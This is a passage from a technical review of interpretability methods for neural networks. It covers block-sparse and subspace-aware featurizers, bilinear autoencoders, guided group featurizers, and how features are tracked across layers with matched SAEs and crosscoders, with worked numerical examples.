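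Couplings should be mostly positive between the atoms of a captured manifold, because they are active together, and negative between the atoms of a shattered one, because activity in one rules out activity in the others. Either sign is evidence that the atoms belong together, so the method ignores the sign and looks for groups of strongly coupled atoms. It then uses PCA to check whether each group's codes vary mainly along a few directions.

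The researchers took the three most important atoms for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and tested how well five measures of similarity grouped the nine atoms by concept. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed. The Ising couplings gave some of the clearest groups, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Nine atoms are too few to show that the Ising model is worth the extra work.

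Without labels, the full method recovered groups of atoms for temperature, colours and political bias from a BatchTopK SAE. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, whose atoms together appear to represent how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues present this as a hypothesis from the method, and they report no intervention to check whether Llama uses it.

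Couplings can also mislead. They exclude associations that run through a third atom, but two separate concepts can still have a strong coupling if they depend on each other directly in the training text. The method works least well for dilution, where positive and negative couplings mix and the groups are hard to separate. The researchers found that Llama's SAEs are in this condition. They describe regrouping as a workaround until there are featurizers that treat a whole geometric object as their unit.

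## Which methods take a whole subspace or manifold as their unit?

A circle of weekdays lies in a plane, so one remedy is to build the dictionary from planes or other small subspaces instead of directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) did this for vision models with what it called a block-sparse featurizer. Its atoms are grouped into fixed blocks, and each block turns on or off as a whole. Few blocks are active on any one input, but the coefficients inside an active block can take any value, positive or negative. Statisticians and signal-processing researchers had studied sparsity over groups since the 2000s, and vision scientists had already learned feature subspaces from photographs.

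### Counting blocks instead of atoms

Fel and colleagues start from the additive mixture of manifolds and add one assumption, that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of b dimensions. The code z is then a list of blocks z₁, z₂ and so on, each with b coordinates, and block g contributes z_g D_g to the reconstruction. The best code for an activation x minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ‖z‖₂,₀

where ‖z‖₂,₀ is the number of blocks that are not entirely zero. Unlike an L1 penalty, this one charges λ for switching a block on, and nothing for where in the block the point lies.

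The objective follows from a statistical model. Each block is off with some fixed probability, and when it is on, its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball. Given an activation with random noise, the most probable code minimises the expression above. The penalty λ is larger when there is more noise and when the blocks are on less often.

Suppose a six-dimensional activation has three blocks of two perpendicular directions each, with coordinates

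(3, 3), (4, 0), (1, −2)

The blocks have lengths √18 ≈ 4.24, 4 and √5 ≈ 2.24. If two blocks may be active, the featurizer keeps the first two whole and sets the last to zero, which leaves a squared error of 5. An SAE that could keep any four coefficients, of either sign, would keep 3, 3, 4 and −2, leaving a squared error of 1. Blocks are therefore somewhat less accurate for the same number of coefficients, but the code has two active units to interpret instead of four.

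The featurizer ranks blocks by length because the axes inside a block are arbitrary. If we turn the first block's axes by 45°, its coordinates change from (3, 3) to (4.24, 0), but the point in activation space doesn't move. The sum of the coordinates falls from 6 to 4.24, so an L1 penalty would be lower for the new axes. The length is 4.24 with either set of axes. A rule that gives the same result for every set of axes can depend only on the length.

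For the same reason, block-sparse featurizers don't apply ReLU, which would confine a two-dimensional block to a quarter of its plane.

Finding the exact minimum means comparing combinations of blocks, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. Fel and colleagues tried three approximations:

- The Vanilla version computes all the blocks with a linear encoder and keeps the k longest. With blocks of one dimension, it is a TopK SAE that allows negative coefficients.
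- The Grassmannian version also keeps the k longest, but the directions within each block must be perpendicular and of length one. It reuses the decoder as the encoder, apart from one learned scale.
- The Group Lasso version multiplies each block by 1 − θ/‖z_g‖, or by zero if that is negative, and penalises the sum of the blocks' lengths. With a threshold θ of 2.5, the three blocks above become (1.23, 1.23), (1.5, 0) and (0, 0). Like an L1 SAE, it shrinks what it keeps.

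### Recovering known manifolds

To test whether blocks find manifolds, Fel and colleagues used a benchmark much like that of Bhalla and colleagues, with sums of four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. This time there were 128 manifolds, half of them line segments and half curved shapes. The dimensions of their subspaces total about 240, more than the space has, so the subspaces must overlap.

For each manifold, the researchers took the block whose activity best predicted the manifold's presence and measured how much of the manifold's contribution that block alone reconstructed. For the SAE, they used as many of the best-fitting atoms as the manifold's subspace has dimensions.

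| Featurizer | Average R² for one manifold |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces known | 0.99 |
| The three block-sparse versions | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMIXAE | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 |

This score measures whether one unit accounts for a manifold, not how well the featurizer reconstructs the whole activation.

SMIXAE and the mixture of factor analysers are two other designs from 2026 for language models. SMIXAE, by Francel, sends the activation through many small "experts", each with its own low-dimensional bottleneck, and keeps the experts with the largest bottleneck values. Fel and colleagues raised its score to 0.85 by removing its rectifier, which favours positive values, and selecting experts separately for each input.

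The mixture of factor analysers, which Shafran and colleagues applied to language models, covers activation space with regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. The model assumes that every activation comes from exactly one region. When several regions are plausible, it averages them with weights that add up to one. This average can't reproduce a sum, a limitation it shares with SpaDE's landmarks. If an activation is the sum of four perpendicular contributions of length one, the best average gives each a quarter of its true length and leaves 56% of the squared length unexplained. In the test, the model's overall R² levelled off near 0.47.

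The subspaces it had learned were still useful. When Fel and colleagues selected several of them for each activation and summed their contributions, the score rose to 0.88. They call this a heuristic because it drops the assumption the model was trained on.

Fel and colleagues generated the data by the rule their own featurizers assume, and ran the competing methods themselves. The table therefore shows how the methods compare if activations are sums of manifolds, and is not a neutral ranking of how they would perform on language models.

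### Blocks that split and merge

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test on the Grassmannian version. Their data had 128 features, with four present at a time, and they used 256 three-dimensional blocks, with four active at a time. They considered this setting ideal for the method. They gave the SAE the same number of parameters and tried two ways of grouping its atoms after training, one of which used partial correlations, which measure how two atoms vary together once the others are known. They also made a second dataset in which some features tended to occur together.

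| Method | R², independent features | R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by a PCA method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, atoms grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping an SAE's atoms afterwards comes close to the block result when features are independent. It does worse when features are correlated, because features that occur together look like parts of one manifold. The block scores are lower than those of Fel and colleagues, who reported the best of many settings and scored the SAE differently, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

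The blocks failed mainly because features split across several of them. Over ten training runs that differed only in their random start, a feature needed either one block, two blocks or more than eight to reach an R² of 0.8. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none was inherently too hard for one block to capture. Using 128 or 512 blocks instead of 256 didn't stop the splitting, and when eight blocks could be active at once, every feature split.

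Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that ended up sharing a feature. The blocks in each pair began to specialise in the feature at about the same time, early in training. Their subspaces grew more alike at first, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. The researchers suspect that each block learns only from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces whatever distinguishes it from its partner. They don't fully understand the result, because two perpendicular halves of a manifold would work best if they were active together, but the paired blocks seldom were.

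The remedy is a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. For each input, the featurizer goes through the blocks from longest to shortest until it has accepted k of them. If a block's subspace overlaps by more than 0.1 with that of a block already accepted, the featurizer skips it and credits the accepted block with a win. Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer be selected for the same input, so each learns to reconstruct the whole feature and their overlap grows. Once the overlap passes 0.5, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. The tournament starts only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks that later settle on different features overlap at first. On the correlated dataset, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

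The opposite failure is merging, in which one three-dimensional block held up to three unrelated straight features. Blocks of different sizes should prevent this, so Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a featurizer with 128 blocks of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three. The larger blocks tended to be longer because they had more coordinates, and they captured the straight features. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's dimension favored the smaller blocks too much. Penalizing each dimension also failed, as did replacing the fixed number of active blocks with learned thresholds. A correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training never reached it. Once a feature has settled in a block, moving it raises the loss for a long time.

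### How large should a block be?

Nobody knows the true manifolds in a real network, so Fel and colleagues had to choose the block size b by another criterion. Reconstruction error is no help because it always falls as blocks get larger. They used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy:

bits = which blocks are active + their coordinates + the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

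Blocks save the most bits in the first term. Specifying which 8 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the same 24 directions individually, out of 12,288, takes about 247 bits.

They measured this on DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images and represents each image as a grid of patches. They set the accuracy at an R² of 0.8 because rounding the activations that coarsely barely affected how well a probe could classify or segment images, though estimating depth needed about 0.9. The Grassmannian version took fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity, and did best with two to four dimensions per block. The Vanilla version did best with one to three, so in some settings no larger block beat single directions. The SAE had as many atoms as the other featurizers had blocks, and so fewer directions in total,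 though the formula does add bits for the extra directions. The number of bits changed little around the best block size, so Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any exact size.

They also measured how much of its space a block uses when it is allowed 16 dimensions. Their measure, stable rank, is 1 if a block varies along one direction and 16 if it varies equally along all of them. The average stayed near three, so they conclude that DINOv3's concepts are roughly three-dimensional.

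That figure depends on the measure, because stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. By effective rank, which the paper also reports, the Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about 60% to 66% of their 16 dimensions, or around ten. A block that varies in three dimensions also need not contain a three-dimensional concept, since the merged blocks in the synthetic test would have looked the same.

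### What blocks found in vision models

The curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, are the best-known example of one feature split across several neurons. SAEs trained on the network divide curve orientations even more finely. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional Grassmannian block that was active at every orientation.

As a synthetic curve turned through 360°, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. A wave with one cycle per turn accounted for 59% of its variance, a wave with two cycles for 18% and one with three for 12%. The loop therefore ripples, like the representation of character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To check whether the block itself created the ripples, the researchers fed it a plain circle with added noise. The waves with two and three cycles then accounted for 0.04% of the variance each.

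Fel and colleagues regard the curve as the underlying feature and think each detector captures only part of it. They call the SAE's many atoms an artefact of the method. That argument is weaker for the neurons, because they are part of the network itself. The block is compatible with either description. Only an intervention could show whether later layers use the angle or the separate detectors, and the researchers describe all their results up to this point as purely statistical.

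To look for blocks in DINOv3 that respond to lighting, they rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, under a moving simulated sun and ranked the blocks by how closely each followed the sun's movement. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. The length of the sunlight block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. Because brightness is a single quantity, this is better evidence that blocks can capture properties of a scene than that those properties need several dimensions.

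Blocks also detected ImageNet categories better than single SAE atoms did, and had activation maps that varied more smoothly across an image. Blocks had some advantage in the category test, because the researchers fitted the best direction inside each block to the category, while an atom had only one coefficient.

The causal evidence comes from SDXL, an image generator. Fel and colleagues prompted it for a pretzel and, during generation, replaced one block's activations with activations from other inputs. Different replacements produced different pretzels. For hats, men and coffee, they fitted a flexible two-dimensional grid, called a Kohonen map, to the block's activations and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring points produced similar images, although the grid's axes had no clear meaning. The researchers argue that the images stay natural because steering keeps the block's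 activations in regions where real activations are common, but they report no measurement of this.

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained their own block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model. Removing or adding blocks had the expected effects. But most of the features they tested were split among several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. So splitting also happens outside synthetic data.

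### Subspaces in language models

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same idea to language models and give a theoretical reason for it. Suppose a feature lies in a subspace of d dimensions, its activations have length t, and an SAE may use at most k atoms for it at a time, with k smaller than d. To keep the error below ε on every input, the number of atoms N must satisfy

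N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. For a six-dimensional feature with one active atom, halving the error multiplies this minimum by 32. With two active atoms it grows fourfold, and with three it doubles. With six, six atoms are enough for perfect reconstruction.

The bound requires the feature's values to fill a patch of the sphere in its subspace. Haiku's character count doesn't do this because it is a thin curve in six dimensions, so far fewer atoms may be enough for it. The bound also applies only when the SAE has too few active atoms available for the feature. Dalili and Mahdavi showed this on synthetic data with TopK SAEs. When they cut the number of active atoms from 64 to 32, the number of atoms that shared most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional features, that number stayed near eight.

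They also prove that under an L1 penalty, adding any further direction inside the feature's subspace lowers the loss, even when the existing atoms span it. The proof doesn't cover TopK training.

The subspace-aware SAE works much like the Vanilla block-sparse featurizer, but adds a penalty that weakens directions a block hardly needs, so that blocks can adapt their size to the feature. On synthetic data, the penalty lowered the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2 and left it at 7.9 for eight-dimensional features. This makes fixed block size less of a problem, but 4.2 is still far too high for a one-dimensional feature.

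Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 blocks of six directions each on GPT-2, with 20 blocks active per token. They compared the blocks with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same number of directions and active coefficients.

| Measure on GPT-2 | Blocks | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families, such as weekdays (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
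| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The gains are large, but parts of the comparison favour blocks. For concept families, the researchers compared a whole block with single SAE atoms. To identify the member of a family, they used one block or up to six atoms, chosen by how well they detected the family in general. An atom that responds equally to every weekday scores well on that criterion but can't distinguish one day from another. Block size also matters. With two directions per block instead of six, absorption in concept families rose to 43.4%, close to that of the best SAE.

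The automatic explanations may score lower because a short description of when a block is active has to cover everything the block responds to. For example, one GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. The block might represent one broad feature for time or several features that have merged.

In Mistral 7B, a single block contained all the months in a ring, in calendar order. Removing the block's component from the activation lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9% on prompts that called for a month. On other prompts, adding a vector in the block's subspace raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%, while control vectors never raised it above 8.3%. Interventions on a similar block for weekdays had similar effects. The month interventions changed whether the model named a month,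 but they did not move the activation around the ring to change which month it named.

Fel and colleagues suspect that plain block sparsity doesn't suit language, because it ignores structure such as order in time. There is also evidence that many features in text models don't need blocks. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of different sizes on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 atoms had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 atoms. If most atoms were pieces of manifolds, we would expect more of them to shift or narrow as the dictionary grew. However, the experiment didn't test for manifolds directly, and about 30% of the features had no match in at least one larger SAE.

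### Products instead of planes

Blocks assume that a flat subspace is enough to describe where a feature lies. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, chose a unit that can describe curved surfaces. Each unit computes two weighted sums of the activation x and multiplies them:

f = (l · x)(r · x)

Sums of such products can describe any quadratic surface centred on zero, including spheres and cones. For example, if l and r both pick out x₁ in one unit and x₂ in another, the two units add up to x₁² + x₂². This sum is the squared length of a two-dimensional block. It has the same value everywhere on a circle around zero, so it detects the circle regardless of the angle. However, such sums cannot distinguish x from −x.

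The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of an activation's coordinates instead of the activation. With 1,024 coordinates, there are about a million products, but an algebraic shortcut gives the reconstruction error without computing each one. The time still grows with the square of the number of units. Training on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

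To find manifolds, Dooms and Gauderis force the units through a narrower layer and look for groups that this layer combines. For each group, they use only the weights to find the three most important directions in activation space, then plot activations along them. In one group, the first digits of years lay on an off-centre circle. They examined about 50 groups and, judging by eye, found some non-linear structure in roughly half. They did no causal tests, so it is unclear whether the model uses these structures.

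Matching-pursuit SAEs, which Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, keep single directions as their units but change the encoder. The encoder picks the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. Each choice can therefore account for earlier ones, but every active atom requires a separate step. Jerpelea and Ananthram considered this approach for the splitting problem, but objected that it encourages atoms to combine features in a new way.

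### Telling blocks what to learn

Labels can also reduce splitting. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) starts from the Vanilla block-sparse featurizer on DINOv3 and uses photographs in which people have outlined the objects. For example, one block starts with the main directions of the patches that birds cover. During training, a block assigned this way must also reconstruct the difference between the object and its surroundings, and be active on the object's patches.

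With 4,096 blocks, the assigned block reconstructed 42.8% of that difference with guidance and 21.4% without it. Guidance lowered the share of variance that the whole featurizer explained from 80.4% to 76.9%. In smaller models with 75 blocks, AI reviewers compared pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block. They found a specific shared meaning in 93% of pairs with guidance and 60% without it.

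The more informative test withheld half of the object categories from the guidance. For a withheld category, the best block detected 66% of the images containing the object, compared with 57% for unguided blocks, at about the same false alarm rate. The benefit therefore extends to objects without labels. But the labels are outlines of objects, and a network's own concepts may be of other kinds, such as light or texture. Nobody has comparable labels for most abstract concepts in language models.

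### The curve inside the block

| Method | Shape of the unit | Main cost | Tests on real networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizer | Flat subspace, fixed size | Splitting and merging | Vision, with some steering |
| Subspace-aware SAE | Flat subspace, partly adjustable size | Slightly worse reconstruction | Language, with steering |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Quadratic surface | Time grows with the square of the number of units | Language, by inspection |
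| Guided group featurizer | Flat subspace, fixed size | Labelled outlines | Vision |

None of the flat methods finds the curve that a feature follows within its subspace. The statistical model behind block sparsity treats every point inside a ball as equally likely, so it contains no curve. Suppose a block has found exactly the plane in which the weekdays form a circle. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre, where no weekday lies, but the featurizer treats it as just as valid a value as Tuesday.

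Steering from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday still requires fitting the circle, either with a spline through labelled averages or with an unlabelled grid like the one for SDXL. The block makes this easier by reducing thousands of dimensions to a few and removing most of what other features contribute. But if the manifold has split between two blocks, a curve fitted in either one will miss part of the shape.

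## What does it mean for a feature to be spread across layers?

A block, like a single atom, describes activations from one place in the network. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature local if it belongs to one layer or a narrow band of layers, and global if several layers build it or it lasts through many. A global feature can arise in three ways.

A feature can persist across layers. A vector that an MLP writes to the residual stream at layer 3 is still there at layer 20, unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it.

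A feature can change after a layer has written it. Later layers may detect the feature and add more of the same vector, which amplifies it. They may also add a different vector, which makes the feature's direction drift.

Or several layers can compute the feature together, which is called cross-layer superposition. Ordinary superposition spreads a feature over many neurons, and those neurons need not be in the same layer. If we leave out attention, two successive MLPs turn the stream h into

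h + MLP₁(h) + MLP₂(h + MLP₁(h))

If MLP₁ changes the stream only slightly, this is close to

h + MLP₁(h) + MLP₂(h)

which is the output of one wider MLP that contains both sets of neurons. Neurons in neighbouring layers can therefore work almost in parallel. The approximation is more plausible in larger models. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that activations at neighbouring layers become more similar as models grow.

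### Two MLPs that each write half

The numbers in this example are invented. A feature has strength 1 when complete, and two successive MLPs each write 0.5 of it along the same direction. Interference from other features typically changes a reading along that direction by about 0.3. The stream after each MLP has its own SAE, in which an atom for this feature is active only when the reading is at least 0.6.

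After the first MLP, the reading is 0.5 and the atom is inactive. After the second, the reading is 1 and the atom is active at full strength. In the two dictionaries, the feature therefore appears absent at one layer and complete at the next, as if the second MLP had computed it alone. Interference would make this contrast less sharp on real inputs. Lowering the threshold would catch the half-built feature, but it would also let through more false readings.

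A threshold isn't the only obstacle. Even exact readings of the stream can't always tell us how the feature was made:

| | Persists | Amplified | Computed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP writes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second MLP writes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading after the first MLP | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading after the second MLP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading after the second MLP if we remove what the first wrote | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

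Amplification and joint computation look the same in the activations, so we have to intervene to distinguish them. An MLP that amplifies a feature reads the part already in the residual stream, so its contribution disappears if we remove that part and rerun the rest of the network. In joint computation, the second MLP still writes its half after the removal, because it computes that half from other information in the stream.

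The test is harder to interpret in practice because a real MLP may do some of both. Later layers also sometimes partly restore what an intervention removed. An MLP that compensated in this way could look as if it had already been computing its share independently.

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a real feature that forms over two layers, but we can't tell from its gradual improvement how much the later heads depend on the earlier estimate. Shi and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in crosscoder atoms that write to many layers.

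### Matching atoms between layers

Most of the evidence comes from SAEs trained separately on each layer. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 atoms each. They measured the correlation between each atom's activity and that of every atom in the next layer over 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed through if it correlated at 0.95 or higher with an atom in the next layer.

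By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers. Others lasted longer, such as a feature for panic that persisted from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 along the way. The automatic labels for its copies still varied, from the word "panic" to a sense of urgency or crisis.

The researchers also looked for the vanished features in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of the features there, and suggested that they may have split or merged. Splitting alone could explain a disappearance, because if the next SAE covers a feature with two atoms, each active on half of the feature's tokens, each atom has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the original.

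The turnover may also come partly from the SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same layer learn different atoms, so we would expect many failed matches even if the network changed nothing between layers.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched atoms across layers of Gemma 2 2B using only the weights. They paired each atom in one layer with exactly one atom in another, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared difference. Before comparing the atoms, they scaled each one by its activation threshold, because residual stream vectors get longer from layer to layer and the thresholds grow with them. They then used a language model to judge whether the labels of paired atoms meant the same thing.

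Matched atoms starting from layers 10, 12 and 20 gradually became less similar in meaning, but the similarity remained noticeable for about five layers. In the earliest layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning. The choice of SAEs was probably part of the reason, since the average number of active atoms fell from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rose to 125 at layer 4. One-to-one matching also assigns every atom a partner, even when its feature has only just appeared.

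The researchers then skipped a layer by matching one layer's atoms to the next layer's and passing the first layer's code to the next layer's decoder. From layer 10 onward, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. But reusing the earlier layer's own reconstruction, without matching, worked at least as well, so the result may mainly show that neighbouring activations are similar.

A feature's direction can change a lot over several layers even when it is very similar between neighbouring layers. If the direction turns by 15° per layer, its cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is 0.97, but after six layers it is perpendicular to where it started.

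The features that persist most clearly tend to be simple. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the labels of matched atoms from layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2. The average similarity between labels was 0.68 for the strongest matches and 0.16 for weak ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. Most of the strongly matched pairs in GPT-2 responded to a single name, such as "Cruz" or "Scott". A token's identity is in the residual stream from the start, so these pairs are weak evidence of how long abstract features last.

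### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues avoided matching by training a single SAE on activations from all layers of a model, usually a Pythia model. Each activation was a separate training example, so the same atom could be active at any layer. They expected an atom to become active when a layer wrote its feature and to stay active on that token in later layers.

To test this, they measured the variance of the layer numbers at which an atom was active, weighting each layer by how active the atom was there. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for one atom was 54% to 88% of the variance for all atoms combined, so most atoms were not tied to a particular layer. But on a single token, an atom's variance was about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. An atom might be active at layer 2 on one token and at layer 5 on another, but rarely at both layers on the same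 token.

A feature that simply persisted across layers would not produce this pattern. The researchers suspected that each layer might store the same information in a slightly different format, so they applied a linear map to each layer's activations to translate them into the last layer's format. The atoms then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern barely changed. The SAE's design may also contribute, because it kept only the 32 largest coefficients for each activation, so a persistent feature could drop out when later layers added stronger features.

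Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the activations from all layers into one vector. They thought this might suit cross-layer superposition better. It could also, in principle, capture information that no single layer contains, like the belief geometry that Shai and colleagues found. But a single code for all layers can't show at which layer a feature becomes active, so they abandoned the approach.

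### Where a new feature comes from

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) also covers what each layer adds to the stream. For each residual-stream atom in Gemma 2 2B, it finds the atom with the highest cosine similarity in each of the previous layer's stream, the attention output and the MLP output. It then checks which of these possible predecessors were active on the same token.

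If only the predecessor in the residual stream was active, the feature had probably persisted. If only the MLP or attention predecessor was active, the feature was probably new. If both kinds were active, the layer had probably processed an existing feature. Sometimes no predecessor was active, especially in layers 0 to 5. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLP alone and more came from the previous layer.

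Removing a predecessor often deactivated the later atom. The effect was smaller when other predecessors were active too. We would expect this if several parts of the network contribute to a feature, but the result doesn't show whether those parts work independently.

Cosine similarity can also miss the contributors. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which two atoms together predict a third, the target. In Pythia-160M, one predictor came from the stream after layer 7, the other from the MLP output of layer 8, and the target from the stream after layer 8. The researchers removed the MLP atom's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target's activity changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

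Of 262,735 combinations, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88% of those, the target's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both contributors, so a search with that threshold would have missed them. Even a threshold of 0.4 would have missed 62%. In Gemma 3 4B, where the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations, a threshold of 0.7 would have missed 54% of the strong effects.

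Geometry can account for some of these misses. If a target direction is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.58.

In a smaller test on Pythia, Droste and colleagues removed the atom from the earlier stream and measured the MLP atom's activity instead. It changed strongly in 92% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. In these pairs, the MLP was responding to a feature already in the stream, which fits step-by-step computation better than two layers working independently. But they had ranked the pairs by how strongly the two atoms interacted in predicting the target, so we can't infer from the percentages how common either kind of computation is in the whole model.

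### What separate dictionaries cost

When each layer has its own SAE dictionary, a feature that persists across layers is counted once in each of them. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so SAEs with about 16,400 atoms each give about 426,000 atoms in total. If each feature lasted five layers, there would be only about a fifth as many distinct features.

*ReSAE* (2026) tries to remove the duplicates before training. It fits a linear map plus a constant to predict the activations at one chosen layer from those at the previous chosen layer. Each SAE then trains on what the map fails to predict. This removes features that persist, but it could also remove part of a jointly computed feature. Both halves in the example above always occur together, so the map can partly predict the second half from the first, even though the second MLP doesn't use the first half to compute the second.

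Duplicates also clutter circuit diagrams, which trace how atoms influence each other. A persistent feature appears as a chain of atoms, each activating its own copy in the next layer. Shi and colleagues cite a seven-step chain. Small errors accumulate across the steps, so if each step accounted for 95% of the influence, all seven together would account for only about 70%.

Because of these copies, changing a feature at one layer may not be enough to steer the model. When Laptev and colleagues tried to stop Gemma from writing about scientific concepts, changing related atoms at several layers worked better than changing only the atoms they had started with.

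When layers compute a feature jointly, the diagram can be wrong as well as too long. In the example of two MLPs, it would show the second MLP computing the whole feature and leave out the first. Sorting atoms by their active predecessors would not correct this, because the atom after the first MLP is inactive, so the feature would look new.

It is also unclear how many extra features a network could represent by sharing them between layers. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) considers two models that represent the same number of features, though one has half as many neurons. It argues informally that cross-layer superposition could make up the difference only if the number of features shared between layers grew faster than linearly.

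Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for features spread across layers. Existing bounds limit how many features can be recovered from a single activation with a given number of dimensions. We can't extend them to two layers of d dimensions by replacing d with 2d, because the later activation already includes the earlier one and no part of the network reads both at once. To derive a bound for both layers, we would first need to define the joint representation it applies to.

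## Can crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders recover features that span layers?

A dictionary trained from outside the network can read several of its layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, built such a dictionary at Anthropic. Their crosscoder computes one sparse code from a token's activations at all layers and rebuilds every layer from that code:

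z = ReLU(x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + b)

x̂ₗ = zDₗ

Here xₗ is the activation at layer l. Each layer has its own encoder Wₗ and decoder Dₗ, and the decoder also adds a constant offset. The code z is the same for all layers, so each atom has one coefficient but a separate direction at each layer. An atom can therefore represent a feature whose direction changes across layers.

In the example of two MLPs that each write half of a feature, one crosscoder atom can represent the feature at both layers, with a decoder vector half as long at the first layer as at the second. The encoder adds up the evidence from both layers, so the half-written feature at the first layer doesn't have to pass a threshold by itself.

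Training minimises

Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖D₁ᵢ‖ + ‖D₂ᵢ‖ + …)

where Dₗᵢ is atom i's decoder vector at layer l. The penalty thus multiplies each coefficient by the summed lengths of the atom's decoder vectors. A more obvious choice would be to join these vectors into one long vector and use its length, √(‖D₁ᵢ‖² + ‖D₂ᵢ‖² + …).

Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum for two reasons. First, it helps to uncover features that belong to particular layers, because it discourages small decoder vectors in layers where the atom hardly helps. If an atom has a decoder vector of length 1 at one layer, adding a vector of length 0.1 at another raises the sum by 0.1 but the joined length by only 0.005. Second, the sum makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. Four SAEs with one active atom each incur the same penalty as one crosscoder atom with four vectors of length 1. Using the joined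 length, which would be 2, would halve the crosscoder's penalty. The joined length does give a better trade-off between error and the number of active atoms, so the researchers suggest it for work that needs neither property.

### What the shared code found

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer transformer and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. When both had the same total number of atoms, the crosscoder's loss was much lower than the SAEs', which means that a lot of structure repeats from layer to layer. But each crosscoder atom has 18 encoder and 18 decoder vectors, so training a crosscoder with a million atoms takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with a million atoms each. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

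That loss penalizes an atom for every layer it writes to, so it measures how sparsely each layer can be described. To measure how sparsely the whole network can be described, we would count a feature that lasts through all 18 layers as one active atom in the crosscoder and 18 in the SAEs. By this count, the crosscoder did much better.

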